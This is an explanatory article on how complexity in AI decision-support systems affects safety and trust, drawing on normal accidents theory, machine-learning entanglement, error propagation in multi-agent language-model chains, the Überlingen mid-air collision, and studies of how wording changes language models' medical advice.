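# Complexity in AI decision-support systems and its effects on safety, trust and liability

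## What decision-support systems are and what makes them complex

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. It may score a patient's risk of sepsis for a doctor, alert an air traffic controller that two aircraft are converging, forecast tomorrow's demand for a power company, or list possible targets for an army. The *operator* is the person who reads the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide the functions of these tools into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (forecasting enemy troop movements, for example) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action). A tool can perform one or more of these functions. Such software has existed for decades, but current interest comes mostly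 from tools that use artificial intelligence (AI) to combine more data than a human analyst could read.

In medicine, American law links decision support to the user's own judgement. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency reads that exclusion. The law firm Covington lists the criteria in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Two of the criteria are that the software supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, and that it is intended partly to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely primarily on the software. A tool whose users cannot check its reasoning may still be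 decision support in the everyday sense, but it does not meet the second criterion.

### Advising and acting

Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets with no further human input. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. A decision-support system can make the same mistake, but harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore call the risk from autonomous weapons direct and the risk from decision support indirect.

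The distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous systems is not firm. The American Patriot missile system can be either, depending on a setting. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage a target, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. An operator can also move a decision-support tool closer to autonomy, without any change to the software, by approving every recommendation without examining it.

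### One output, from sensor to decision

An example from shipping includes both kinds of system. When ships that run on liquid hydrogen are refuelled, or "bunkered", escaping hydrogen can burn or explode. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) analyses a design in which an AI tool assists the staff of a bunkering control room.

A model takes sensor readings and predicts whether, 200 seconds ahead, the hydrogen will exceed its lower flammability limit, the lowest concentration at which it burns in air. Models of this type commonly produce a probability, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which the tool issues a warning. A lower threshold misses fewer leaks but produces more false alarms. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so it cannot be made from the sensor data alone. The warning then appears on a display in the control room. Showing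 the sensor readings and the estimated probability beside the alarm gives the operator more to check than the alarm alone. The operator then decides whether to trigger safety barriers that may stop the hydrogen from reaching the limit.

If the limit is exceeded anyway, an emergency shutdown starts automatically, without a forecast or an operator. The AI tool is useful because it gives people a chance to act earlier and avoid a costly shutdown.

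The operators, the sensors and model, and the company with its bunkering procedures together form a *socio-technical system*. The term matters because the system can fail even when the model is good. Flehmig and colleagues give the example of an installation where the AI is reliably monitored, but the operators are untrained and managers put speed before safety. Testing only the model would not reveal these problems.

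### Hand-written rules and learned models

An engineer could build a simpler warning tool with a rule that sounds the alarm if any sensor reads above half the flammability limit for ten seconds. Anyone can read that rule, object to it, or trace a false alarm back to it. Many older decision-support tools, called expert systems, consist of rules like this, but often have so many that their combined effect is hard to foresee.

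A learned model gets its rule through training rather than from a programmer. In the most common method, *supervised learning*, developers collect past examples and people label each with the right answer, such as "leak" or "no leak". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program compares the model's output for each example with the label, measures the error with a formula called a loss function, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the model gives good answers on the training examples and, if developed carefully, may also do so on new cases that resemble them.

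*Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) explains that unsupervised learning looks for patterns, such as clusters, in data without labels, while self-supervised learning takes its training answers from the data themselves, for instance from the order of words in a sentence. The large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots were first trained by self-supervised learning, and developers can adapt them to a new task with fairly little extra data.

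A learned model is useful because it can pick up patterns that no expert thought to write down, but the finished model contains no readable statement of those patterns. Its answers are statistical and depend on which examples the developers chose and how people labelled them. The model still gives an answer when a case is unlike anything in its training data, and that answer may look just like a good one.

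### Complicated and complex

A mechanical watch is complicated because it has many parts, but a watchmaker can take it apart, study each piece and predict how the whole will run. This method fails for a *complex* system, because its behaviour depends on how the parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, stress that complexity has little to do with size. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a few simple rules about their neighbours. This tiny game produces patterns that one could hardly guess from the rules.

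Behaviour that belongs to the whole and to none of the parts is *emergent*. McDermid and colleagues show what this means for accidents by comparing two cases in aviation. If bad manufacturing makes a brake seize and a tyre burst on landing, a part has failed. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were different, since the unsafe behaviour emerged from the whole system, pilots included. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that Boeing had pointed regulators to the successful record of the subsystem concerned in a military tanker, although it differed in the airliner in ways that pilots did not know about. (That subsystem moved the aircraft's controls by itself, so it was not decision support.)

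Something similar can happen around an advisory tool even when the software has no fault. Flehmig and colleagues describe how a highly reliable AI system and untrained, inattentive operators can together produce a culture of complacency that nobody planned. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) extends the idea to AI development and the environments in which AI operates. It also links complexity to *nonlinearity*, which means that an effect is out of proportion to its cause.

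### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The best-known account of how complexity causes accidents is sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which rests on two properties of systems. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can readily see. *Tight coupling* means that parts depend on each other so closely that a disturbance in one reaches the others before anyone can step in.

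Tight coupling and complex interactions can occur separately. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) gives a dam as an example of a tightly coupled system with simple interactions. When part of a dam fails, everyone understands what is happening, but nobody can isolate the damage. A university is loosely coupled but has complex interactions. Its parts interact in unexpected ways, but a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision next month. Trouble arises when a system has both properties, as nuclear plants, aircraft and military early-warning systems do.

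Perrow argued that every system has small failures because nothing that people design, build or operate is perfect. Designers add safeguards against the failures they can foresee. But in an interactively complex system, two or more failures will occasionally combine in a way that no one foresaw, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before the operators have worked out what is wrong. Such accidents may be very rare, but Perrow called them "normal" because he considered them inevitable in these systems. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign systems in which such an accident could be catastrophic.

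The model case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Four failures coincided, each of which the staff could easily have handled on its own. The operators received correct but misleading indications and made things worse by responding as they had been trained. Over half the reactor core melted. The case is uncomfortable for designers of decision support because accurate information and obedient operators contributed to the accident.

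### The reply from safety engineering

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that Perrow identified the right two properties but reject his conclusion. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means backup parts and extra safety devices. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and can backfire. For example, in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), reports that all the software problems in flight tests of one NASA experimental aircraft came from the system that managed its redundant computers, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

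Engineers can also remove a hazard altogether, cut unnecessary complexity, or make parts less dependent on each other. Dulac and colleagues argue that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though with some loss of efficiency and functionality. Their main example is air traffic control, whose designers divided the airspace into sectors with limited and controlled handovers, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

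*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the reply, also disputes the evidence for Perrow's theory. Commercial aircraft, which Perrow classed as complex and tightly coupled, have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which ranks lower on both, has a terrible accident history. Perrow had also conceded that the ratings may partly reflect how often each industry had accidents, which would make the argument circular. However, Perrow cites a study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker (1999) that measured complexity and coupling and supported the theory.

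The criticism that Perrow thought only of redundancy is too strong, at least for the later writings. The encyclopedia entry explicitly recommends decoupling, suggesting that nuclear operators stop storing spent fuel on top of their reactors, and says that most industries have become simpler or more loosely coupled over time. The remaining disagreement is more about people than engineering. Perrow doubted that owners and managers would pay for the safer design. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that the risks behind famous disasters, including Three Mile Island, were well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act. Perrow's account gives them some support, because three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before.

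For decision-support tools, the reply is the more useful side of the debate because it implies that coupling depends on design. An operator with time and independent information loosens the coupling between a wrong output and its consequences much more than one with 200 seconds and a single alarm.

### Reliable parts and safe systems

Leveson and colleagues also object to Perrow's assumption that an accident requires a failure. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though every part worked as specified. As expected, its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated this signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines.

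Reliability is a property of parts doing what their specifications require, but safety has to be judged on the whole system. McDermid and colleagues define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and limit harm to physical injury or damage to health. Assaad and Williams adopt a broader definition from a 2023 textbook by Leveson, "the freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes". The broader definition suits decision-support tools better because it also covers a family losing a benefit when an official follows a wrong score, or a government starting an unnecessary war. However, it leaves open who decides what counts as undesirable. Assaad and Williams raise this question but answer only that safety depends on context.

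### Three kinds of complexity in AI tools

Assaad and Williams, two engineers at the Australian National University, apply these ideas to a state's decision to resort to force. They knew of AI being used for that decision only indirectly, through intelligence collection and analysis, so they imagined a tool that would support it directly. In this tool, one set of models processes data from widely scattered sensors to detect departures from peacetime conditions, such as missile launches or unusual traffic on strategic routes. Another set searches intelligence data, media reports and transcripts for outliers. Both feed a threat analysis, which goes to the decision maker and to a third set of models that suggests strategies for using force. The decision maker also has human advisers and is free to ignore the tool.

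*Interactive and nonlinear complexity* comes from the number of linked components, both inside and outside the tool. Assaad and Williams associate it with misinformed decisions. Part of their imagined tool learned an adversary's movement patterns from civilian data gathered in peacetime, and those patterns stop holding in a crisis. A wrong prediction of where the adversary is and will go next could then lead to an unnecessary and ineffective attack. The tool's layout makes this worse because the threat analysis feeds the strategy models. A mistake in the analysis therefore reaches the decision maker twice, and the two outputs may seem to confirm each other.

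*Software complexity* lies in the learned models, whose outputs are statistical and whose inner workings are hard for people to interpret. As a result, the decision maker cannot tell what a recommendation is based on, or whether a surprising one is an error or a real warning. This makes it hard to reach calibrated trust, meaning confidence that matches the tool's reliability for the case at hand. According to Assaad and Williams, however, a tool can surprise its users only within the limits of its purpose and capabilities.

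*Dynamic complexity* comes from speed and scale. AI develops faster than safety rules and law, and it processes data faster than any person can. In decision-support systems, the result is mismatched timescales. Sensor readings may arrive within seconds and an intelligence report after days, so a recommendation can combine information from different times without accurately describing the situation at any one of them. The training data are older still and may reflect a political situation that has since changed.

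This analysis rests on an imagined case, supported by history and research on other systems, and it doesn't measure how complex a given tool is. The case is also extreme, because a tool for decisions about war would get its first realistic test in an actual crisis, whereas a hospital can compare thousands of sepsis warnings with what happened to the patients. The categories also overlap. Assaad and Williams discuss civilian data in a military tool under both interactive and dynamic complexity. A single flaw, such as an outdated training set, can mislead the decision maker, escape inspection and get worse over time.

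## How errors spread between connected parts

How far a flaw such as an outdated training set spreads through a system depends on the connections between its parts. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts. Each of n components can pair with n − 1 others, and counting each pair only once gives n(n − 1)/2 possible connections. Ten components have 45 possible connections, and twenty have 190.

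The formula counts only pairs, but some faults occur only when three components interact, and twenty components form 1,140 groups of three. Most pairs in a well-designed tool never interact, however, and twenty components in a simple chain have only 19 direct links. But some links don't appear on any diagram. Two programs that exchange no data may still read the same sensor, run on the same server, or rely on the same nurse to type in a patient's weight. To rule out such links, an engineer has to consider all 190 pairs, which also makes it hard to certify a tool by checking every path an error could take.

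### One wrong reading, followed to the screen

In this hypothetical example, a hospital tool lists the ward patients most likely to need intensive care. One patient's blood-pressure cuff is too small, so it reads too high and hides a dangerous fall in pressure. The numbers below are invented.

| Stage | What happens to the error | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The cuff records 112 instead of 88 | A nurse at the bedside sees both the number and the patient, and can measure again |
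| First model | The estimated risk of sepsis comes out at 12% instead of 35% | A percentage, with the blood pressure beside it only if the designers chose to show it |
| Second model | It combines the sepsis risk with age and laboratory results, and puts the chance of needing intensive care at 9% instead of 24% | Another percentage, with no trace of the cuff |
| Ranking | The patient falls from 3rd place to 14th, and eleven others move up | A position, but not how close the scores were |
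| Display | The screen lists the first ten patients | Ten names, none of them this patient's |

The error is easiest to catch at the bedside and hardest to catch on the screen where the doctor decides whom to visit. The doctor sees no suspicious warning to question, because the patient's name is simply missing. Laboratory results that pointed strongly to sepsis could have stopped the error from spreading, since the second model might then have kept the patient near the top of the list despite the wrong blood pressure.

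A wrong label in the training data enters earlier and spreads more widely. If the people who prepared the data marked patients as "no sepsis" whenever the diagnosis came after a transfer to another ward, the model learns to give similar patients low scores, even if every cuff in the hospital is accurate. Retaking a reading can't fix this. Assaad and Williams note that large technology companies outsource most labelling to workers in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, who are unlikely to grasp every nuance of an unfamiliar setting. They add that when a tool gives a poor recommendation, the source of the error may be hard to find.

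### Parts that follow their specifications

An accident can happen without a bad reading or a wrong label. Leveson describes one at an English chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred. This rule is sensible for most faults because it gives people time to look before anything changes.

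A computer controlling a reactor received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. By coincidence, catalyst had just been added to the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. More reliable parts would not have prevented this, because the specification lacked a requirement about how two parts worked together: the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve.

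That computer controlled the plant directly, but Leveson rejects the common argument that software that only advises people is not critical to safety. In 1995, the pilots of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali in Colombia wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart identified it as R, so a pilot typed R into the flight management system, which helps crews navigate. In that system's database, R stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. The chart and the database each had a workable naming scheme, but the schemes did not match.

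### Why changing one input can change everything

Engineers contain errors in ordinary software by dividing a program into modules with firm boundaries, so that they can change one module without disturbing the others. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning erodes these boundaries. They called the problem *entanglement* and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They wrote from experience with live systems at Google, so the paper explains how the problem arises but does not measure how common it is.

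Entanglement arises because training adjusts all the input weights together, and the best weight for one input depends on what the others contribute. For example, a power company might use a model that forecasts demand from temperature, humidity and the day of the week. If the company moves its thermometer to a sunnier roof and retrains the model, the weight on temperature will probably change. The weight on humidity may change too, although nobody touched the humidity sensor. Adding an input, removing one or selecting different training data can have the same effect.

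Even a repair can cause harm. Suppose the thermometer has always read two degrees too high. The model learned from those readings, so its forecasts allow for the error. If a technician corrects the thermometer without telling the forecasting team, the model will keep compensating for an error that no longer exists. Sculley and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever a model takes input from something another team maintains, including another model.

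Developers sometimes save time by building one model on top of another. A hospital with a sepsis model for adults might produce one for children by training a small second model to correct the first one's output. The second model then depends on the first one's mistakes. If the developers improve the adult model, the old corrections no longer fit and the children's scores may get worse. When several models are stacked this way, improving any one of them can make the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock".

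Other departments may also feed a model's scores into their own software without telling the model's developers. This creates tight coupling that nobody designed and that people may notice only when an update breaks something. It helps to restrict access to the output and to give each user a frozen copy of an input until someone has checked the new version, though frozen copies go out of date. Neither measure deals with feedback, in which decisions based on a model change the data it later receives.

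### Chains of language models

Newer tools can consist of several *agents*, programs that use a large language model to do part of a task and pass on the result, usually as text. One agent might summarise a patient's notes, a second suggest a diagnosis and a third write the recommendation. An agent that receives a mistake may copy it, build on it or correct it.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that testing only the final answer hides which of these happened. They measured separately how each agent assembled its input from earlier messages and how it processed that input, then used both measurements to predict how errors would spread through the system. The tests covered three language models, six arrangements of agents and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. The method averaged 0.84 on a scale where 1 means the predictions put the test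 conditions in exactly the right order and 0 means no relation. A simpler statistical method without the separate measurements scored 0.47. The spread of errors is therefore fairly predictable, but only for someone who can look inside the system.

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that predictions of mistakes improved when they used the exchanges between agents as well as the receiving agent's own behaviour. But following the risk over several steps added little. In systems where agents work one after another, it raised the accuracy score by 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

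Passing text through more agents can reduce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no support. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked hallucinations through chains of three agents. Their hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, a drop of about a third. Each handover also slightly reduced factual consistency and quality, so the later agents removed some errors but introduced others.

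These experiments tested language models on each other's output, without clinicians or controllers acting on the results. They are still evidence that adding a part doesn't always make errors grow. Whether a chain amplifies a mistake depends on what each agent does with its input, so a developer has to measure that for each tool.

### Two alerts from one source

Operators often guard against error by looking for a second source that agrees with the first. This agreement is weaker evidence if both sources can make the same mistake.

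Suppose two tools check for the same condition, which is present in 1% of the cases examined (the base rate). Each tool detects 90% of the cases with the condition and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 have the condition and 9,900 do not. One tool flags 90 of the 100 and 990 of the 9,900, which makes 1,080 alerts. The chance that an alert is correct is 90/1,080, or 8.3%. This differs from the 90% detection rate, which is the share of cases with the condition that the tool flags.

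If the two tools' errors are independent, the second tool flags 90% of the 90 true cases that the first one found, which is 81, and 10% of the first tool's 990 false alarms, which is 99. A case that both tools flag therefore has a 45% chance (81/180) of being a true case.

If both tools read the same feed and always agree, the second repeats all 1,080 of the first tool's alerts. The chance that an alert is correct stays at 8.3%, but an operator who treats the second alert as independent evidence will overestimate that chance more than fivefold.

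Many real pairs of tools probably fall in between. If a faulty sensor makes the second tool repeat half of the first one's false alarms, and the second tool still flags 81 of the 90 true cases, the double alerts consist of 81 true cases and 495 false ones. A double alert then has a 14% chance of being true, which is much closer to the chance for a single alert than to the chance for two independent ones.

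The base rate, meaning how common the condition is, matters as much as the tools do. The next table changes only the base rate and keeps the tools' error rates the same.

| Base rate | One alert, or two from tools that always agree | Two independent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 45% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 98.8% |

A tool that performs well in a specialist clinic, where half the patients have the disease, would produce mostly false alarms if a hospital used it to screen everyone.

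Even tools bought from different suppliers may not be independent, since both may have learned from the same data or use the same sensor. Sculley and colleagues describe a related problem with combining models. The combination often works well because the models make different errors, so improving one model can make the combination less accurate if its remaining errors are more like the others'. The military tool that Assaad and Williams imagine has the same weakness as the two tools that share one feed, because one threat analysis reaches the decision maker by two routes.

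Nobody can tell from two alerts on a screen how independent they are, so the designers have to show where each one came from. In this example, if only one of two independent tools raises an alert, the two results cancel and the chance returns to 1%. An operator with time can then look for more evidence.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on both aircraft. One of the crews had received contradictory instructions and had well under a minute to choose between them. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, published their findings as *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

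An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart. Each aircraft also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio signals. TCAS first warns of traffic and then, about 35 seconds before a predicted encounter at that height, issues an instruction to climb or descend. It is a decision-support system because the crew has to carry out the instruction. The devices on two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends, but nothing coordinated those instructions with the controller's.

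Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The Zurich controller was alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched the radar to a backup mode, which disabled a visual conflict warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know the warning was disabled, and nothing on the screen showed this. The main telephone lines were also off. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich, without success. Meanwhile, a delayed Airbus needed help to land at Friedrichshafen, which kept the Zurich controller moving between two workstations.

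The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend, which, according to the BFU, strengthened the crew's belief that they had chosen correctly. But the repetition came from the same person looking at the same radar, so, like the second alert from a shared feed, it added no independent evidence.

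The controller saw the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. The radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and no automatic link sent TCAS instructions to the ground. The Boeing crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but a call from the Airbus drowned out part of the message. An alarm in the control room had sounded once, but nobody had heard it.

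The BFU concluded that either protection would have worked without the other. The aircraft would have passed at a safe distance if both crews had followed TCAS, and the controller's late instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS worked as designed. It could reverse its instructions in some circumstances, but the conditions for a reversal were not met when both aircraft were descending together. Before the accident, engineers had developed a modification that, in a later simulation, produced a timely climb instruction for the Boeing crew.

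The rules did not settle whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when their instructions conflicted. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, although the operator's rules also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS. The manufacturer's guide for pilots described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. But the Boeing's operator had used clear American guidance to train its crews to follow TCAS.

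This combination had already caused a near miss. In *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts that in January 2001 a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other aircraft followed its own TCAS instruction to descend. The pilots could see each other and swerved in time, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators sent their recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, a few weeks after Überlingen.

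In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS regardless of what a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. It reasoned that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS provides. ICAO accordingly strengthened its procedures from 27 November 2003 to stress the importance of following a TCAS instruction and never manoeuvring against it. American law on medical software takes almost the opposite approach, under which a doctor should be able to review the basis for each recommendation. Such a review could itself cause a collision in the air, because the pilot has only about 35 seconds and another crew is acting on the matching half of the advice.

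The technology changed more slowly. Version 7.1 of TCAS, which the FAA dates to June 2008, can reverse its instructions in more situations, including some in which both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. The BFU also recommended that Zurich always have at least two controllers on duty, that workstations show when the conflict warning is unavailable, and that the audible alarm continue until someone acknowledges it. It asked ICAO to start developing a way to send TCAS instructions automatically to controllers' screens. This could have shown the Zurich controller, about half a minute before the collision, that the Boeing crew had also received an instruction to descend.

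## Small changes, large effects and feedback

In the earlier hospital example, the patient with the badly fitting cuff fell to 14th place and disappeared from the doctor's screen because the list stopped at ten names. A fall to 11th would have had the same result. This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in a score can reverse a recommendation. The word "nonlinear" also covers at least two other effects, which should be kept separate from this one. Inputs can have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, and in feedback, a recommendation changes the data that people later use to judge it. Assaad and Williams use the word more loosely, for faults whose causes and effects are not directly related.

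### Thresholds and combinations

Suppose a sepsis tool raises an alert when a patient's estimated risk reaches 30%.

| Change in estimated risk | Size of the change | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|---|
| From 4% to 29% | 25 points | No alert before or after |
| From 29% to 31% | 2 points | A new alert |
| From 31% to 90% | 59 points | The same alert as before |

Only the smallest change alters the advice. A nurse who sees just the alerts would not know that the first patient's risk had risen sevenfold.

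A threshold can hide a large change as well as exaggerate a small one. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), language models assigned two patients probabilities of receiving a medical resource, then saw the same case with one extra sentence about one of the patients. When the sentence was about caring for others, GPT-5-mini switched its choice in 81% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Flash in only 19%. Yet DeepSeek's probabilities moved further on average than those of any other model tested. In some cases they started so far below 50% that even a large increase did not bring them above it.

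Changes that are safe separately can cause a failure when combined. For example, three parallel power lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, supply a city that uses 180, so each normally carries 60. If one line closes for maintenance, the other two carry 90 each and nobody loses power. If two close, the last line would have to carry 180, so its protective equipment disconnects it and the city loses its entire supply. A tool that checked each maintenance request separately would correctly report that closing either line alone is safe, but it would miss the blackout caused by closing both.

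Anyone who predicts by extending a straight line will get both examples wrong. The nurse has seen a rise of 25 points make no difference and expects the same of another 2. The grid controller has often closed single lines without trouble and expects no trouble from closing a second. More experience of this kind reinforces these mistaken expectations, because all of it comes from the range in which nothing happens. Testers face the same difficulty if they change one input at a time. A tool with 20 yes-or-no inputs allows 20 single changes from any starting case but has more than a million possible combinations.

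### How wording changes medical advice

The wording of a case is part of a language model's input, including features that should have no bearing on treatment. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changing the patient's gender where it was medically irrelevant. Four models then recommended whether the patient should manage at home, come in, or have a test or referral. Extra spaces raised the rate of changed advice about managing at home by about 6 percentage points, and more colourful language by about 13.

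Those models included GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old, and the experiment did not show whether doctors' answers would have varied too. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added that comparison by putting the same three questions to five models and ten physicians. The models were given 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases, and the physicians were given a subset. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The answer that most of a group of three physicians gave to the original version counted as correct.

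GPT-4o answered 91.7% of the original versions correctly, and the physicians 90.5%. When the researchers made the patient's language more colourful, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 15.9 for another model, Qwen2.5-32B. MedGemma-27B started with the lowest accuracy but never lost more than 3.6 points. A hospital that chose a model by its score on tidy test cases could therefore pick a less stable one.

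A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, in which case the advice should change too. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. Averaged over four kinds of rewrite, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this comparison is biased in their favor because the selection removed the cases where their majority answer had changed.

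Newer models seem steadier, at least when only the choice of words changes. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. They paraphrased the ethically important phrases, replacing 20% to 100% of the words, and ran each version ten times. On average, fewer than 9% of answers departed from the model's usual choice, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that did so when the text was unchanged. Reversing the meaning of a phrase, such as which treatment the patient preferred, changed the answers far more often, as it should.

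This result is consistent with the earlier ones because the paraphrases did not add typing errors or an emotional tone. *Framing Matters* (2026) found that, across six model families, telling a story in value-laden terms changed decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing it did, while making the story more vivid had no extra effect.

A chatbot's advice can also depend on who describes the case. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compares three chatbots' advice on 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms. When the cases were written in the third person, every chatbot gave a definite recommendation every time. When an anxious patient described the case, Claude gave no definite recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since a patient's fear of an operation is relevant to whether to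 operate.

A remark from a bystander can have a larger effect. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) summarises a test of 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, a tool for the public. When the case description played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high. Race and gender had no significant effect. An odds ratio of this size would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to 57%, and a 50% chance to 92%.

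Designers can find many of the fragile cases in advance, because they tend to be those on which the model is least certain. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) examines a model that answers questions about medical images. The model was right 78.7% of the time, but rewording the questions flipped 74% of its predictions. Further training cut that to 13%. Setting aside the least certain fifth of cases then reduced flips from 12.1% to 5.7% and errors from 8.6% to 3.3%. A hospital could send the least certain cases to a doctor without showing the model's answer.

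Doctors are also sensitive to how a case is presented. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 36 medical students judge cases in their original form, as conversations between two AI agents, or as AI-written summaries. The students recommended fewer tests and more care at home after reading the AI-written versions, but the models' advice did not shift in this way. The rewriting may have removed clinical details or made them less prominent. A tool that only summarises notes can therefore change a clinical decision.

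A drawback of very steady advice is that patients whose doctors all relied on one model would receive its preferred answer, and an update could change that answer for all of them at once. Chandak and colleagues tested models on 50 dilemmas. In 24 of these, neither option won more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians, so patients who consulted different doctors would have received a range of advice. The typical model nevertheless gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about four-fifths of the 50 cases. Replacing GPT-5.2 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol changed the majority recommendation in 6 of the 50.

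### Predictions that make themselves true

All these experiments compare advice with a fixed answer. But when people act on a prediction, they can change the outcome later used to check it.

A hypothetical hospital treats everyone with a certain illness, then introduces a model that flags 100 patients as likely to die. With treatment, 60 of them would die and 40 would live. The doctors conclude that treating flagged patients is futile and stop, and all 100 die. The share of correct flags rises from 60% to 100%, even though the new policy causes 40 more deaths. The following table adds 100 unflagged patients, who are still treated.

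| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors stop treating flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 60 | 100 |
| Deaths among 100 other patients | 20 | 20 |
| Flags followed by death | 60% | 100% |
| Deaths that the model had flagged | 75% | 83% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| All deaths | 80 | 120 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is a standard score for prediction models. It is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Every measure of the model in the table improves, and the harm appears only in the last row, which concerns the patients.

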